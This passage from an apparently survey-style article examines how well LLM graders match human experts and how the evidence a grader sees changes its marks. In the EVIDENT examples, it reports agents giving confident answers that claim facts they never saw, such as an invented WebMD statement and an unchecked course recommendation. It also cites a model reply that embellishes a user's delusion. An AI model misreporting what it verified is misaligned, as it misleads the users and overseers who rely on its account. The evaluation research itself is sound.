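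In simulations where the correct label was known, the test accepted 88 percent of graders that were more accurate than the humans with 100 items, and 98 percent with 200. It accepted fewer than 5 percent of graders that were less accurate than the humans. Omar and colleagues then ran 18 models on 20 real datasets, and 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed with their standard prompt. In 49 of those 71, the mixed panel had higher agreement than the all-human panel, which is further evidence that agreement between humans is not an upper limit.

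On one image dataset with independent correct labels, nine setups were at least as accurate as the average human, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate setups passed. The test is much less informative when people barely agree. A grader that answers at random can pass if human alpha is below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only if alpha is at least 0.2. The test also can't detect an error that the grader and all the experts share.

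### When more than one mark is defensible

All these rules assume that each item has one correct mark, even if the experts sometimes miss it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, argue that this is often false. A report might state its main uncertainty clearly but only in an appendix, and a careful expert could defend either a pass or a fail. If the form allows only one answer, the label reflects how the expert resolves doubt as well as what they think of the report.

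Here is how this can select the wrong grader. Suppose that 70 of 100 reports are clear, and that the experts consider both marks defensible on the other 30 but choose "pass" when forced:

| | Grader X | Grader Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 70 clear reports | 68 | 60 |
| Mark on the 30 doubtful reports | Fail | Pass |
| Agreement with the experts' forced marks | 68% | 90% |
| Agreement if either mark counts on doubtful reports | 98% | 90% |

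Grader Y scores far better on the usual measure because it leans the same way as the experts on unclear reports, even though it makes five times as many errors on the clear ones.

Guerdan and colleagues describe the process with a formula for each item:

forced marks = F × E × response sets

The response sets are the combinations of marks that people would accept after careful thought, with the share of people who hold each one. Table E gives the probabilities of slips of attention, and table F gives the probabilities of how people choose when they accept more than one mark. One theorem shows that even without slips, nobody can work out the response sets from the single marks people are forced to choose, unless the form has an option for every combination, such as "either is defensible". Another shows that unless one measure of a grader's performance is an order-preserving rescaling of another,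 there are possible cases in which the two measures rank a pair of graders differently.

That theorem doesn't establish how often such cases occur, so Guerdan and colleagues ran simulations. Agreement with a single label was an unreliable way to choose a grader when people and graders resolved doubt in opposite directions. Raters' random errors usually mattered less because they affect the comparison of every grader similarly. Collecting three ratings per item instead of one helped more than changing the measure. When the form had an option for every combination of marks, one rating per item worked as well as three did without those options.

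They also compared five models as graders of toxic online comments. The ratings they worked from don't separate "not toxic" from "hard to say", and they don't show how many of the people who gave either answer would also have accepted "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues tried several assumptions about that share and measured how often each model would make the same decision as the human raters about whether to remove a comment:

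| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Model chosen by agreement with the majority label | Best available model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 40% | 0.42 | 1.00 |

Claude Sonnet 3.5 always ranked first on agreement with the majority label, and it was the best choice up to an assumed share of 20 percent. At 30 percent, Mistral Small was the best, and Sonnet's result was about 34 percent lower, which matches the headline figure in the paper's summary. The size of the harm therefore depends on an assumption that can't be checked against the data. Mistral Small's figure climbs from 0.06 to 1.00 as the assumed share rises, which would fit a model that flags nearly every comment and so scores better when more comments count as toxic. The case shows that the choice of standard can reverse a ranking, but not that Mistral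 Small was the better grader.

In the main reply to this argument, Omar and colleagues argue that most people who collect labels want to train, test or compare models, and so need one target per item. For that purpose, the judgement that the annotators share is what matters. In their simulations with two groups of annotators who held different views, a grader that followed the larger group usually passed their test, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated. They consider this correct when the aim is a common standard. For studies of the disagreement itself, they suggest testing each group separately, or rejecting graders that make the panel agree too much as well as those that make it agree too little.

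A report either goes out or doesn't, and a developer can't act on two verdicts at once. The method of Guerdan and colleagues also ends with a yes-or-no decision. It counts a comment as toxic if at least a chosen share of raters would accept that label, and they call the choice of share a matter of policy. They object to letting each expert settle doubtful cases privately before anyone has written down a rule. A team can avoid this by letting experts tick every mark they find defensible and then applying a published rule, for example that a report passes if at least half of the experts would accept a pass. The team still checks the grader against one standard, and can see which disagreements involve reports that the experts found doubtful.

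## How closely graders have matched experts in published studies

In law and finance, the best graders in one comparison agreed with individual experts about as well as two experts agreed with each other. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, present 1,100 tasks that 182 professionals based on their own work. Each task comes with 10 to 30 criteria, and a response either meets a criterion or doesn't. To choose a grader, Akyürek and colleagues took responses by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 of the tasks, and had two experts and three models mark them:

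| Compared with an expert | Cohen's kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

Each model's figures are averages of its agreement with each of the two experts. This makes the comparison fair, because the reference in every row is a single expert. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did equally well, and Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini because it was cheaper.

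Macro F1 averages two F1 scores, one for the criteria that a response meets and one for those it doesn't. For pass/fail marks, Scott's pi equals 2 × macro F1 − 1, so the macro F1 of 0.74 for the 100 research reports corresponds to a pi of 0.48. Kappa is never lower than pi on the same marks, so a macro F1 of 0.813 between the experts implies a kappa of at least 0.626. The published kappa is 0.589, so the two figures can't both describe the same pooled marks. The best graders come out slightly ahead of the experts if the kappa is right, and slightly behind if the macro F1 is right.

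Neither difference means much. At the benchmark's average of 17.6 criteria per task, each rater gave about 3,550 marks. Even if those marks were independent, the margin of error for a kappa of 0.6 would be about 0.03.

Pooling is a bigger concern, because some criteria describe faults that strong models probably commit rarely, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. Combining criteria that are met at different rates can inflate kappa. Each criterion belongs to one task, so it received only two marks from each rater, too few to calculate a kappa for it. But the benchmark sorts its criteria into categories, such as "handling uncertainty", and a kappa for each category would show where the grader is weak.

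### Healthcare

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a review of 134 studies, reported correlations from 0.40 to 0.94. Percent agreement, which the review collected from 13 of the studies, ranged from 66 to 96 percent, with a median of 83 percent. Kappa, collected from 10 studies, ranged from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78.

Graders generally did better on narrow questions. One matched the reference on 89 percent of 13,290 factual statements in accounts of hospital stays, while another reached 73 percent agreement when judging the quality of mental-health counselling. The lowest figure, 66 percent, is harder to compare with the others. The grader in that study chose among four labels for the link between a biomedical term and a concept, and chance usually produces fewer matches with four labels than with two.

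A grader's agreement with experts can depend heavily on how a match is defined. In one study in the review, the grader matched at least one expert on 83 percent of items but matched the majority of experts on only 51 percent. The first standard is very easy to meet, and it gets easier as the experts disagree more. If three experts each chose pass or fail by coin flip, any grader would match at least one of them on 87.5 percent of items on average.

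The range of kappas leaves out one study's results, in which Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.78 when it checked ordinary medical concepts but only 0.24 on concepts that the researchers had altered. In another study, agreement was 80 percent and kappa was 0.59, which the review gives as an example of what happens when one rating dominates. But if the marks were pass/fail, these figures imply about 51 percent agreement by chance, which is what a nearly even split produces, so the gap between agreement and kappa would be the ordinary correction for chance.

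Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, examined 49 healthcare studies and found that 13 used no human experts to check the grader. The other 36 used a median of three. Only 13 of the 49 tested the grader for any kind of bias, and three tested whether the position of an answer affected its mark.

### Weak criteria behind a good average

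*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, the study of replies to users with signs of psychosis, also tested a majority vote of its three graders. The vote's overall kappa with the human consensus was 0.74, slightly below the best single grader's 0.75. Its kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.97 on whether the reply fails to suggest professional help to 0.34 on whether the reply encourages or embellishes the delusion.

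That weak criterion covers some of the most dangerous replies. In one test message, a user claims to have magical powers and to be under attack by forces that look like green shadows. Llama advised the user to create a protective barrier, possibly a "metaphysical" one, and the study presents this reply as a clear example of what the evaluation should catch. A developer who saw only the overall 0.74 would not know that the vote was unreliable on this criterion.

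The kappas for single criteria are rough estimates because they rest on 64 replies to 16 messages. The human standard is also limited because it comes from two raters without clinical training, although clinicians helped to develop the criteria they applied. The raters had a kappa of 0.80 with each other before they settled their differences.

Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, did use clinicians. Community health workers in Rwanda wrote questions like those they would ask a clinician, and five language models and a group of Rwandan clinicians answered them. Six other clinicians evaluated about 3,000 answers to 524 of the questions, scoring them from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. Five graders scored the same answers:

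| Grader | Criteria on which it matched the clinicians |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 of 11 |
| MedGemma | 3 of 11 |
| GPT-5 | 2 of 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 11 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 of 11 |

Gemini was too lenient on eight criteria, and GPT-5 was too harsh on eight.

Williams and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the scores and counted a match if the grader's expected score was at least 95 percent likely to be within 0.2 points of the clinicians'. A grader that gave every answer the clinicians' average score would match on all 11 criteria, even though its scores wouldn't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

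Agreement on individual answers was low. Quadratic weighted kappa averaged 0.22 between a grader and a clinician, 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.53 between two graders. Pairs of clinicians discussed any scores more than one point apart before finalising them, and the study dropped the few cases they couldn't resolve. Without discussion, the clinicians' kappa would probably have been even lower. Since all the remaining pairs of scores were within one point, kappa could be as low as 0.32 only if most answers got similar scores, and this restricted range explains part of the low agreement.

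The graders agreed with one another much better than with the clinicians, so they probably share habits that the clinicians lack. A preference for long answers may be one of them. For each standard deviation of extra length, the odds of a higher score rose by a factor of 3.38 for Gemini and 2.57 for Claude, but only 1.20 for the clinicians. Claude therefore came closest to the clinicians' average scores while favouring long answers far more than they did. (GPT-5's factor was also 1.20, so the habit isn't universal.)

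The clinicians' odds of giving a higher score were 2.65 times as high for answers that other clinicians had written. Williams and colleagues call this a bias, although those answers may have scored higher partly because they were better.

All the graders gave almost every answer a perfect score for avoiding demographic bias, while the clinicians disagreed about it. A grader that always gives the same score gets a kappa of zero, but its percent agreement could still be high on this criterion if the clinicians usually gave high scores too. Williams and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that the models can't recognise such bias, because they tested only one simple prompt, with four scored examples and no Rwandan guidelines. They acknowledge that a richer prompt might narrow the gap.

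Combining the graders helped a little. A weighted average of Claude, Gemini and MedGemma matched the clinicians on five criteria, but Williams and colleagues had chosen the weights that brought the average closest to those same clinicians' scores. A plain average of all five graders matched the clinicians on only one.

### The checks behind HealthBench, PaperBench, GDPval and Bloom

Several widely used evaluations rely on a model-based grader, and their developers chose different statistics to check it.

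*HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, used macro F1 to measure agreement. Physicians wrote criteria for specific conversations, and GPT-4.1 marks each one as met or unmet. Li and colleagues report a macro F1 of 0.57 to 0.71 between the grader and physicians, and 0.57 to 0.73 between physicians, so the grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. Macro F1 doesn't show whether the grader's errors were mostly wrong passes or wrong fails.

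Williams and colleagues suggest that the rubric partly explains why this result differs from their own. A HealthBench criterion might require the answer to name a particular medicine and dose. The Rwandan clinicians in their study instead scored every answer from 1 to 5 on general criteria, such as alignment with medical consensus, which leave much more to the marker's judgment.

MedHELM, another medical benchmark, also uses general criteria (accuracy, completeness and clarity) and 1-to-5 scores. Li and colleagues report an ICC of 0.47 between MedHELM's panel of graders and clinicians, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. The panel thus agreed with clinicians more than they agreed with each other, although Li and colleagues describe disagreement among experts as a ceiling on performance in tasks like these.

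PaperBench, by Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, asks AI agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers and breaks the work into 8,316 requirements to mark. Human experts marked a set of attempted replications, and a grader based on o3-mini reached an F1 score of 0.83 against their marks. The score doesn't measure how often a second expert would have given the same marks. It also counts each requirement once, whereas the benchmark gives some more weight, so a grader that made most of its errors on the heavily weighted ones could have a good F1 score and still misjudge the replication as a whole.

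In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals from 44 occupations compare pieces of work, such as legal briefs or engineering designs, without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. An automatic grader agreed with the experts on 66 percent of comparisons, and the experts agreed with one another on 71 percent. If the two sides each win half the time and nobody declares a tie, chance alone produces 50 percent agreement. The grader then exceeds chance by 16 points and the experts by 21, so the five-point gap is about a quarter of the experts' agreement beyond chance.

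Anthropic's Bloom (December 2025) is a tool that generates scenarios to test a model for a chosen behaviour, such as flattery, and has a grader score the transcripts. Anthropic used Spearman's rho to compare the scores of 11 models with human scores on 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rho, 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, a 95 percent confidence interval around 0.86 runs from about 0.75 to 0.92.

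Rho is suitable for checking how well a grader ranks transcripts by how much of the behaviour they show. But one of Bloom's main results is the share of transcripts that score at least 7 out of 10, and a lenient grader could inflate that share without lowering rho. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.1 agreed with people especially well at the two ends of the scale, which is some reassurance. Sensitivity and specificity at a score of 7 would directly measure how well the grader matches people on which transcripts reach that threshold.

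### What published evaluations leave out

Readers often can't judge the human marks either. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate long-form text. They checked each paper for 20 items that another team would need to interpret or repeat the evaluation:

| Item | Share of papers that report it |
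|---|---|
| Number of outputs that people marked | 85% |
| Number of people who marked them | 77% |
| Instructions to the markers | About half |
| Agreement between markers | 46% |
| How the team resolved disagreements | About 30% |
| A calculation of the sample size needed | None |

The median paper reported 7 of the 20 items. Some omissions are reasonable, since a paper with a single marker has no agreement to report, but only 51 percent of papers with several markers reported how well the markers agreed. Without that figure, readers can't compare a grader's agreement with the agreement between humans.

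Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information on an item, however thin, so the true gaps are probably larger. But their coding was only moderately reliable. In a test on five papers, the other coders' average kappa with the two lead authors was 0.51 on yes/no questions. So the percentages are approximate, but correcting errors of that size wouldn't raise the median of 7 enough to count as good reporting.

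More papers now use human marks to check a grader, which should be a reason to document those marks better. Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting among these papers.

The closest thing AI developers have to a rule is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It was developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Under the standard, a report that relies on an automatic grader must at least say whether the developer compared the grader with human experts, with another automatic grader or with neither. If the comparison was with experts, the report must give their number and qualifications. For full credit, it must also give a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha or Spearman's rho, and say whether the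 comparison covered all the responses or only some.

The standard covers disclosure and sets no minimum level of agreement. A developer who didn't validate the grader can still get full credit by briefly explaining why. Developers have to report agreement between human graders only if people do the main grading, so a report can meet the requirement for automatic graders without that figure.

In the standard's example of good reporting, three experts with doctorates in microbiology mark a random 192 of 1,920 responses, and their average rho with the grader is about 0.8. The grader in the accompanying example awards a point for each correct step of a laboratory protocol, so readers would also need the average difference in points to tell whether it is too generous, and the reporting example omits that figure.

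Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, a few months before the standard came out. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. The table shows the evaluation on which each report did best:

| Report | Applicable items met at least partly |
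|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

The o3 report met 8 of 22 on its long-form questions about biological risk. None of the three fully described how the testers had prompted the model.

### Comparing results across studies

These studies report different statistics, so their figures can't be compared directly. Li and colleagues nevertheless rank healthcare tasks by agreement, giving 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. The 0.47 is MedHELM's ICC, and the 0.71 is the highest macro F1 from HealthBench. Converted to Scott's pi, that macro F1 is 0.41, which is lower than the 0.47 at the bottom of the range.

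Some of the benchmark figures can go on roughly the same scale. The table converts HealthBench's macro F1 to pi and assumes that chance agreement in GDPval is 50 percent:

| Benchmark | Published statistic | Grader with experts, corrected for chance | Experts with one another, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench | Kappa | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| HealthBench | Macro F1 | 0.14 to 0.41 | 0.14 to 0.46 |
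| GDPval | Percent agreement | 0.32 | 0.42 |

After correcting for chance, HealthBench's physicians agreed with one another much less than PRBench's experts did, so matching the experts means much less on HealthBench. Part of the difference in agreement may come from prevalence, since pi, like kappa, falls when one mark is much more common than the others.

A structured rating instrument can produce much higher agreement. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) had o3-mini score clinical summaries with an instrument already validated for human use. The model's ICC with human evaluators was 0.82 (95 percent interval 0.77 to 0.85), and the median difference in scores was zero. That ICC is well above MedHELM's 0.47, but ICCs also rise when the material is more varied, so the gap doesn't measure how much the instrument helped.

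The samples are also selective. Akyürek and colleagues checked their grader, o4-mini, on responses from two models and then used it to score 20. Those two are strong models and may make fewer or subtler mistakes than the other 18. The grader may also score OpenAI's models differently from other companies' models. The psychosis study included only messages from users with psychosis, so we can't tell from it whether its graders would wrongly mark down replies to other users.

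Most of the graders are also out of date. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues built JUDGE-BENCH in 2024 from 20 existing datasets with human marks, and tested 11 models as graders. Agreement varied widely depending on which quality the grader was marking, how expert the human markers were, and whether a person or a model had written the text. The scores of those 11 models are now mainly of historical interest, but agreement also varied in this way in the psychosis and Rwanda studies, which used later graders.

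Newer models don't always agree better with people. GPT-4.1 came out six months before Claude Haiku 4.5 but agreed better with people on PRBench. In Han and Kim's comparison with votes from the public, Haiku 4.5 did better than the much newer Claude Opus 5.5. A team that replaces its grader with a stronger model therefore can't assume the old agreement figure still holds.

High agreement can also come from shared mistakes. Suppose ten of the 100 research reports discuss a plausible uncertainty but miss the main one, and the experts and the grader both pass all ten. Every agreement statistic counts those ten as matches.

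Li and colleagues also worry that a grader may have the same gaps in its knowledge as the model it marks. They found that 36 of the 49 healthcare studies used a grader from the GPT family, and 27 used only GPT graders. If a GPT model writes a clinical summary with an error that GPT models tend to miss, a GPT grader will probably pass it. Li and colleagues say that standard agreement metrics can't distinguish this from accurate marking. That is true of agreement between models, but an expert who recognises the error will fail the summary and lower the grader's kappa. Comparing a grader with experts therefore reveals the errors that the experts can recognise, a check that the 13 studies without experts lacked.

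## Experiments on what the grader is shown

Most of the agreement studies so far measured how closely a grader's marks matched people's without varying the material the grader was shown. But if an agent invents a source and the grader sees only the agent's report, it may have no way to detect the invention, even if it reads the report perfectly. Several research teams have kept the grader model fixed and changed what it sees, often with a large effect on its marks.

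### Why a raw transcript is weak material

The transcript of an agent's work is the obvious material to give a grader, but it mixes tool results with the agent's own messages, which deserve different amounts of trust. Tool results, such as web pages or database rows, come from outside the agent. The agent's messages may be accurate, but they are its own account of the work being graded.

*EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to find what the medical website WebMD publishes about burnout. The agent answered that WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition and offers resources for managing it. The page it had reached was a list of search results, with titles such as "Diabetes Burnout" and "Parental Burnout", and did not contain this statement. A grader that relies on the agent's own account of what it found would pass this answer.

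The facts that decide a grade may also be missing from the transcript, in which case more reasoning about the same text won't supply them. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes two such gaps. One is the state of the world after the run, such as the contents of a file that the agent edited. The other is outside knowledge, such as whether a recommended dosage matches current prescribing information.

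Even when the transcript contains the decisive fact, the grader has to find it. A run of 50 steps on a shopping site may produce 50 screenshots, and the grade may depend on one price in one screenshot. Nam and colleagues explain that a grader given every screenshot at once sees shrunken images, which lose small details. If it gets them in batches, it loses track of things that are far apart in the run.

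### Grounded evidence and its forms

Grounded evidence is material that bears on a criterion and that someone can check apart from the agent's own account. It comes in several forms, and each leaves some questions open:

| Form | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Source passage | Whether a source supports a claim | Whether the agent read the source |
| Reference answer | Whether an answer matches a known correct one | Whether a different answer is also correct |
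| Final file | What the agent produced | How the agent produced it |
| Database change | What the agent created, altered or deleted | Whether the user had agreed to it |
| Tool-log entry | Which action the agent took, and when | Whether the action was sensible |
| Extracted observation | What appeared on the agent's screen | What the extraction missed |

The evidence a grader needs depends on the criterion. A passage from an annual report can show that a sales figure is correct, but not whether the agent opened the report or guessed the figure. To grade research practice, the grader needs the tool log.

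### Extracting evidence before marking

EVIDENT tests agents on 220 tasks on real English and Korean websites. In one task, the user has a tiny apartment and wants IKEA furniture for a cousin who sometimes sleeps over. People wrote a list of checks for each task, stating what an agent must have seen on the site to justify its answer. For the furniture task, the agent must have confirmed that the item works as a bed without dominating the room. The agent can choose any product that meets the checks and take any route through the site. Two annotators independently wrote checks for 50 of the tasks, and a third judged their lists equivalent on 48.

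The grader marks each run in three steps:

1. **Extract.** The grader goes through the screenshots and records the visible text, along with cues such as icons, badges and photographs. Its instructions forbid it to judge success, compare anything with the final answer, or use the agent's thoughts as evidence.
2. **Map.** It splits the final answer into claims. It then links each claim, and each check on the list, to recorded items that might support it.
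3. **Verify.** It decides whether the linked items really support the claims and checks, using nothing else. If it could defend a recommendation only with words such as "likely" or "suggests", the claim counts as unsupported.

Each run gets one of four labels: the agent failed the task, gave a good-looking answer without seeing the required evidence, saw the evidence but claimed more than the evidence showed, or gave a fully supported answer.

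In one task, a user with five years in finance and no technical background wanted a beginner-friendly data analytics certificate on the online course site Coursera. The agent waited twice on the home page, opened nothing, and recommended a Google certificate. It described the curriculum in detail and explained why the course suited someone from finance. The extraction step found a course card on the home page with the title, the provider and the words "Professional Certificate". Nothing on the screen described the curriculum or mentioned beginners. The certificate may well have been a good choice, but the agent never checked whether it was suitable for beginners, which mattered most to this user.

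On this run, the mapping step wrongly counted the course title as proof that the programme's description covered data analytics. Nam and colleagues corrected this themselves, but the label stayed the same because the check on beginners had failed anyway.

Requiring evidence lowers the scores substantially. The best agent, which ran on Gemini 3 Flash, gave an answer that looked successful on 83.2 percent of tasks, but a fully supported one on only 48.6 percent. Its answers lacked required evidence on 12.7 percent of tasks and claimed more than the evidence showed on 21.8 percent.

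To check the grader, people labelled 126 runs. The main grader, Qwen3-VL-235B, gave the same label on 115 of them, or 91 percent, with a kappa of 0.86. Two other models that used the same process agreed with people on 88 and 92 percent. Nam and colleagues then kept Qwen and the runs fixed and changed the input. The table gives agreement with the human labels by length of run:

| What the grader received | 1–17 steps | 18–34 steps | 35–50 steps |
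|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted evidence as text | 89% | 97% | 89% |
| All screenshots, shrunk | 72% | 64% | 68% |
| Batches of eight screenshots, plus text extracted earlier | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| Batches of eight screenshots only | 63% | 58% | 58% |

Swapping one grader model for another changed agreement by at most four percentage points, while swapping extracted text for screenshots lowered it by 17 to 39 points. The difference is still large after allowing for chance agreement. The published agreement and kappa for the main grader imply that about 36 percent of the labels would match by chance. If chance agreement was similar for the other inputs, 72 percent agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.56, and 58 percent to about 0.35.

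The differences between columns mean much less. The overall rate of 91 percent implies that the middle group has only about 35 runs, so its 97 percent rate probably reflects a single disagreement.

The experiment can't show whether selecting the relevant evidence produces the gain, because the full process differs from the screenshot versions in several ways at once. The grader works from text, has covered the whole run in detail, and sees only a short selection in its last step. The extraction step selects almost nothing, since it transcribes the visible text of every screenshot. Selection happens later, when the mapping step picks out items and passes only those on.

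Adding text to the batches of eight screenshots raised agreement from 63 to 70 percent on short runs and left it unchanged on longer ones. Adding text to images was therefore not enough, but this result doesn't distinguish between the other two explanations. A cleaner experiment would also test the grader on the complete extracted text without any mapping and, separately, on the original screenshots that the mapping had picked. If the grader did as well with the complete text as with the full process, selection would contribute little.

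### Search results and reference answers

For factual questions, the missing evidence is usually on the web. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2025), in *SAGE*, built a grader that searches for it. The grader writes a query, reads up to three short results, summarises them, and notes whether they support the answer or what is still missing. It uses that note to write the next query. After a fixed number of rounds, it marks the answer correct or incorrect.

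They tested the grader on five sets of questions. For two of the sets, AmbigQA, whose questions are often ambiguous, and HotpotQA, three graduate researchers also marked the answers with the reference answers in front of them, and the majority decided. The table shows kappa with that majority. The first two columns of results use the same model, GPT-4o-mini, without and with search. The last uses a different model, GPT-4, which compared each answer with the reference answer and did no searching:

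| Answers from | Questions | No search | With search | GPT-4 with reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | AmbigQA | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o-mini | AmbigQA | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | HotpotQA | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | AmbigQA | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | HotpotQA | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

Search raised kappa by at least 0.30 in every row. Without it, the graders mostly erred by accepting wrong answers. One question was who sang the theme song of the television show *Half & Half*. Graders without search accepted the wrong answer, "Erica Campbell". The grader with search found sources naming Melonie Daniels and rejected it.

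The grader with search also makes several extra calls to the model to summarise what it found and reflect on it, and some of this gain could come from those calls rather than from the search results. A fair control would let the grader without search reflect for the same number of rounds.

Search did better than a reference answer on AmbigQA and worse on HotpotQA. The last column uses a stronger model, so this isn't a controlled comparison of the two kinds of evidence. But it is plausible that a single reference answer is a poor standard for an ambiguous question, while search can find support for more than one reading.

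Badshah and colleagues examined 100 cases in which the grader with search disagreed with the human majority. In 23 of them, the grader had misunderstood the question and searched for the wrong thing. In another 15, it found incomplete evidence.

These models are old, and a current model would probably answer more of the questions correctly without searching. It would still need to search for anything that happened after its training ended.

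### Graders that inspect the environment

In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) let graders use tools to check an agent's work, including changes to a spreadsheet that web search couldn't show. They collected 516 runs on 155 tasks covering web research, files, databases and office documents. For web research, the grader could browse. For all other tasks, they replayed the agent's actions to recreate the final state, and the grader could then open files, query the database or look at the screen.

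They tested two models as graders, each with only the record of the run and then with tools as well. The scores are F1, multiplied by 100:

| Task type | GPT-5-mini, record only | GPT-5-mini, with tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, record only | DeepSeek-V3.2, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad web research | 60.8 | 65.9 | 63.7 | 72.5 |
| Deep web research | 68.4 | 75.7 | 62.9 | 82.1 |
| Files | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
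| Databases | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| PowerPoint | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Word | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 |
| Excel | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 |
| Average | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Tools helped both models on every type of task. They helped GPT-5-mini most on office documents, probably because it is hard to tell from a list of clicks and keystrokes what a finished slide looks like. The average gives each task type equal weight, although office documents make up only a fifth of the runs. Weighting by number of runs would lower GPT-5-mini's average gain from 13 points to about 10.

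F1 makes some of these scores look better than they are. For the file and database tasks, Shi and colleagues kept up to three successful and three failed runs per task, so the two were roughly balanced. If success is the positive class, a grader that passed every run in a balanced set would have an F1 of about 67. GPT-5-mini with tools scores 67.3 on the database tasks. Either it gained almost nothing from being able to query the database, or it made enough errors in both directions to cancel the benefit. Sensitivity and specificity would distinguish between these explanations.

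More evidence improved grading more reliably than more reasoning did. With tools, GPT-5-mini averaged 72.4 at low reasoning effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. DeepSeek did no better with reasoning switched on, but its score rose on all the task types tested when it was allowed more rounds of interaction with the environment.

Shi and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their graders with tools consistently beat the best models without them. DeepSeek with tools scored 77.3, against 75 for Gemini 3 Pro without them, but GPT-5-mini with tools did not beat the best models. A strong model can partly make up for missing evidence, presumably by reading the record more carefully. The labels also limit what the study shows about agreement with people, because a vote of six models decided the labels for broad web research. Human annotators labelled the deep web research,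 and people checked the labels that scripts had assigned to the other runs.

### A program that reads application state

In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared a model-based grader that reads screenshots with a program that reads the software's internal state. Their benchmark has 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications. For each application, they generated a program that can look up details such as cell contents, settings, bookmarks and file metadata. The model-based grader first read the agent's reasoning and actions to find the steps that mattered for each criterion. It then marked each criterion from the screenshots of those steps, and could request more screenshots.

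People labelled finished runs of 120 tasks, and both methods used the same checklists:

| | Program reading application state | Model reading selected screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with the same verdict as people | 113 of 120 | 95 of 120 |
| Checklist items with the same mark as people | 97.3% | 92.2% |

The gap is 5 points on single items and 15 points on whole tasks. Tasks in the benchmark have about seven items on average, and a run succeeds only if it passes all of them, so one wrong item can reverse the verdict.

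Many of the model's errors came from agent mistakes that are barely visible on the screen. If an agent types two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, the screenshot looks almost the same. The program reads each cell separately, so it can't confuse the two cases.

In this comparison, the program differs from the model both in how it decides and in what it reads. A model given the contents of the two cells as text might have marked them just as accurately. Wei and colleagues didn't test that, so the result supports using a program where one is available but doesn't show how much of the gap in accuracy would close if the model were given better evidence.

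The program originally agreed with people on 85.2 percent of tasks, only about 6 points more than the model. Wei and colleagues improved it by running an agent on 450 simple practice tasks and comparing the program's marks with those of a model-based grader. The two disagreed on 159 tasks. The program was at fault in 76 of these, and an automatic repair process fixed 68 of them. Most of the program's final lead therefore came from repairs.

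The choice of tasks also favoured the program, because Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks with a criterion that no program could fully check. In a diagram, for example, a program can confirm that an arrow exists but may not be able to tell whether it visibly connects the right two boxes. For a criterion like that, a screenshot may be better evidence than the application's state.

### When less material makes the marks worse

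A grader needs the transcript to judge criteria about an agent's conduct. For example, an agent may be required to ask before deleting anything. If a folder is missing, the final state of the disk is the same whether the agent asked first, asked afterwards or never asked. The grader needs to see the agent's question, the user's reply and the delete command, in order and with timestamps.

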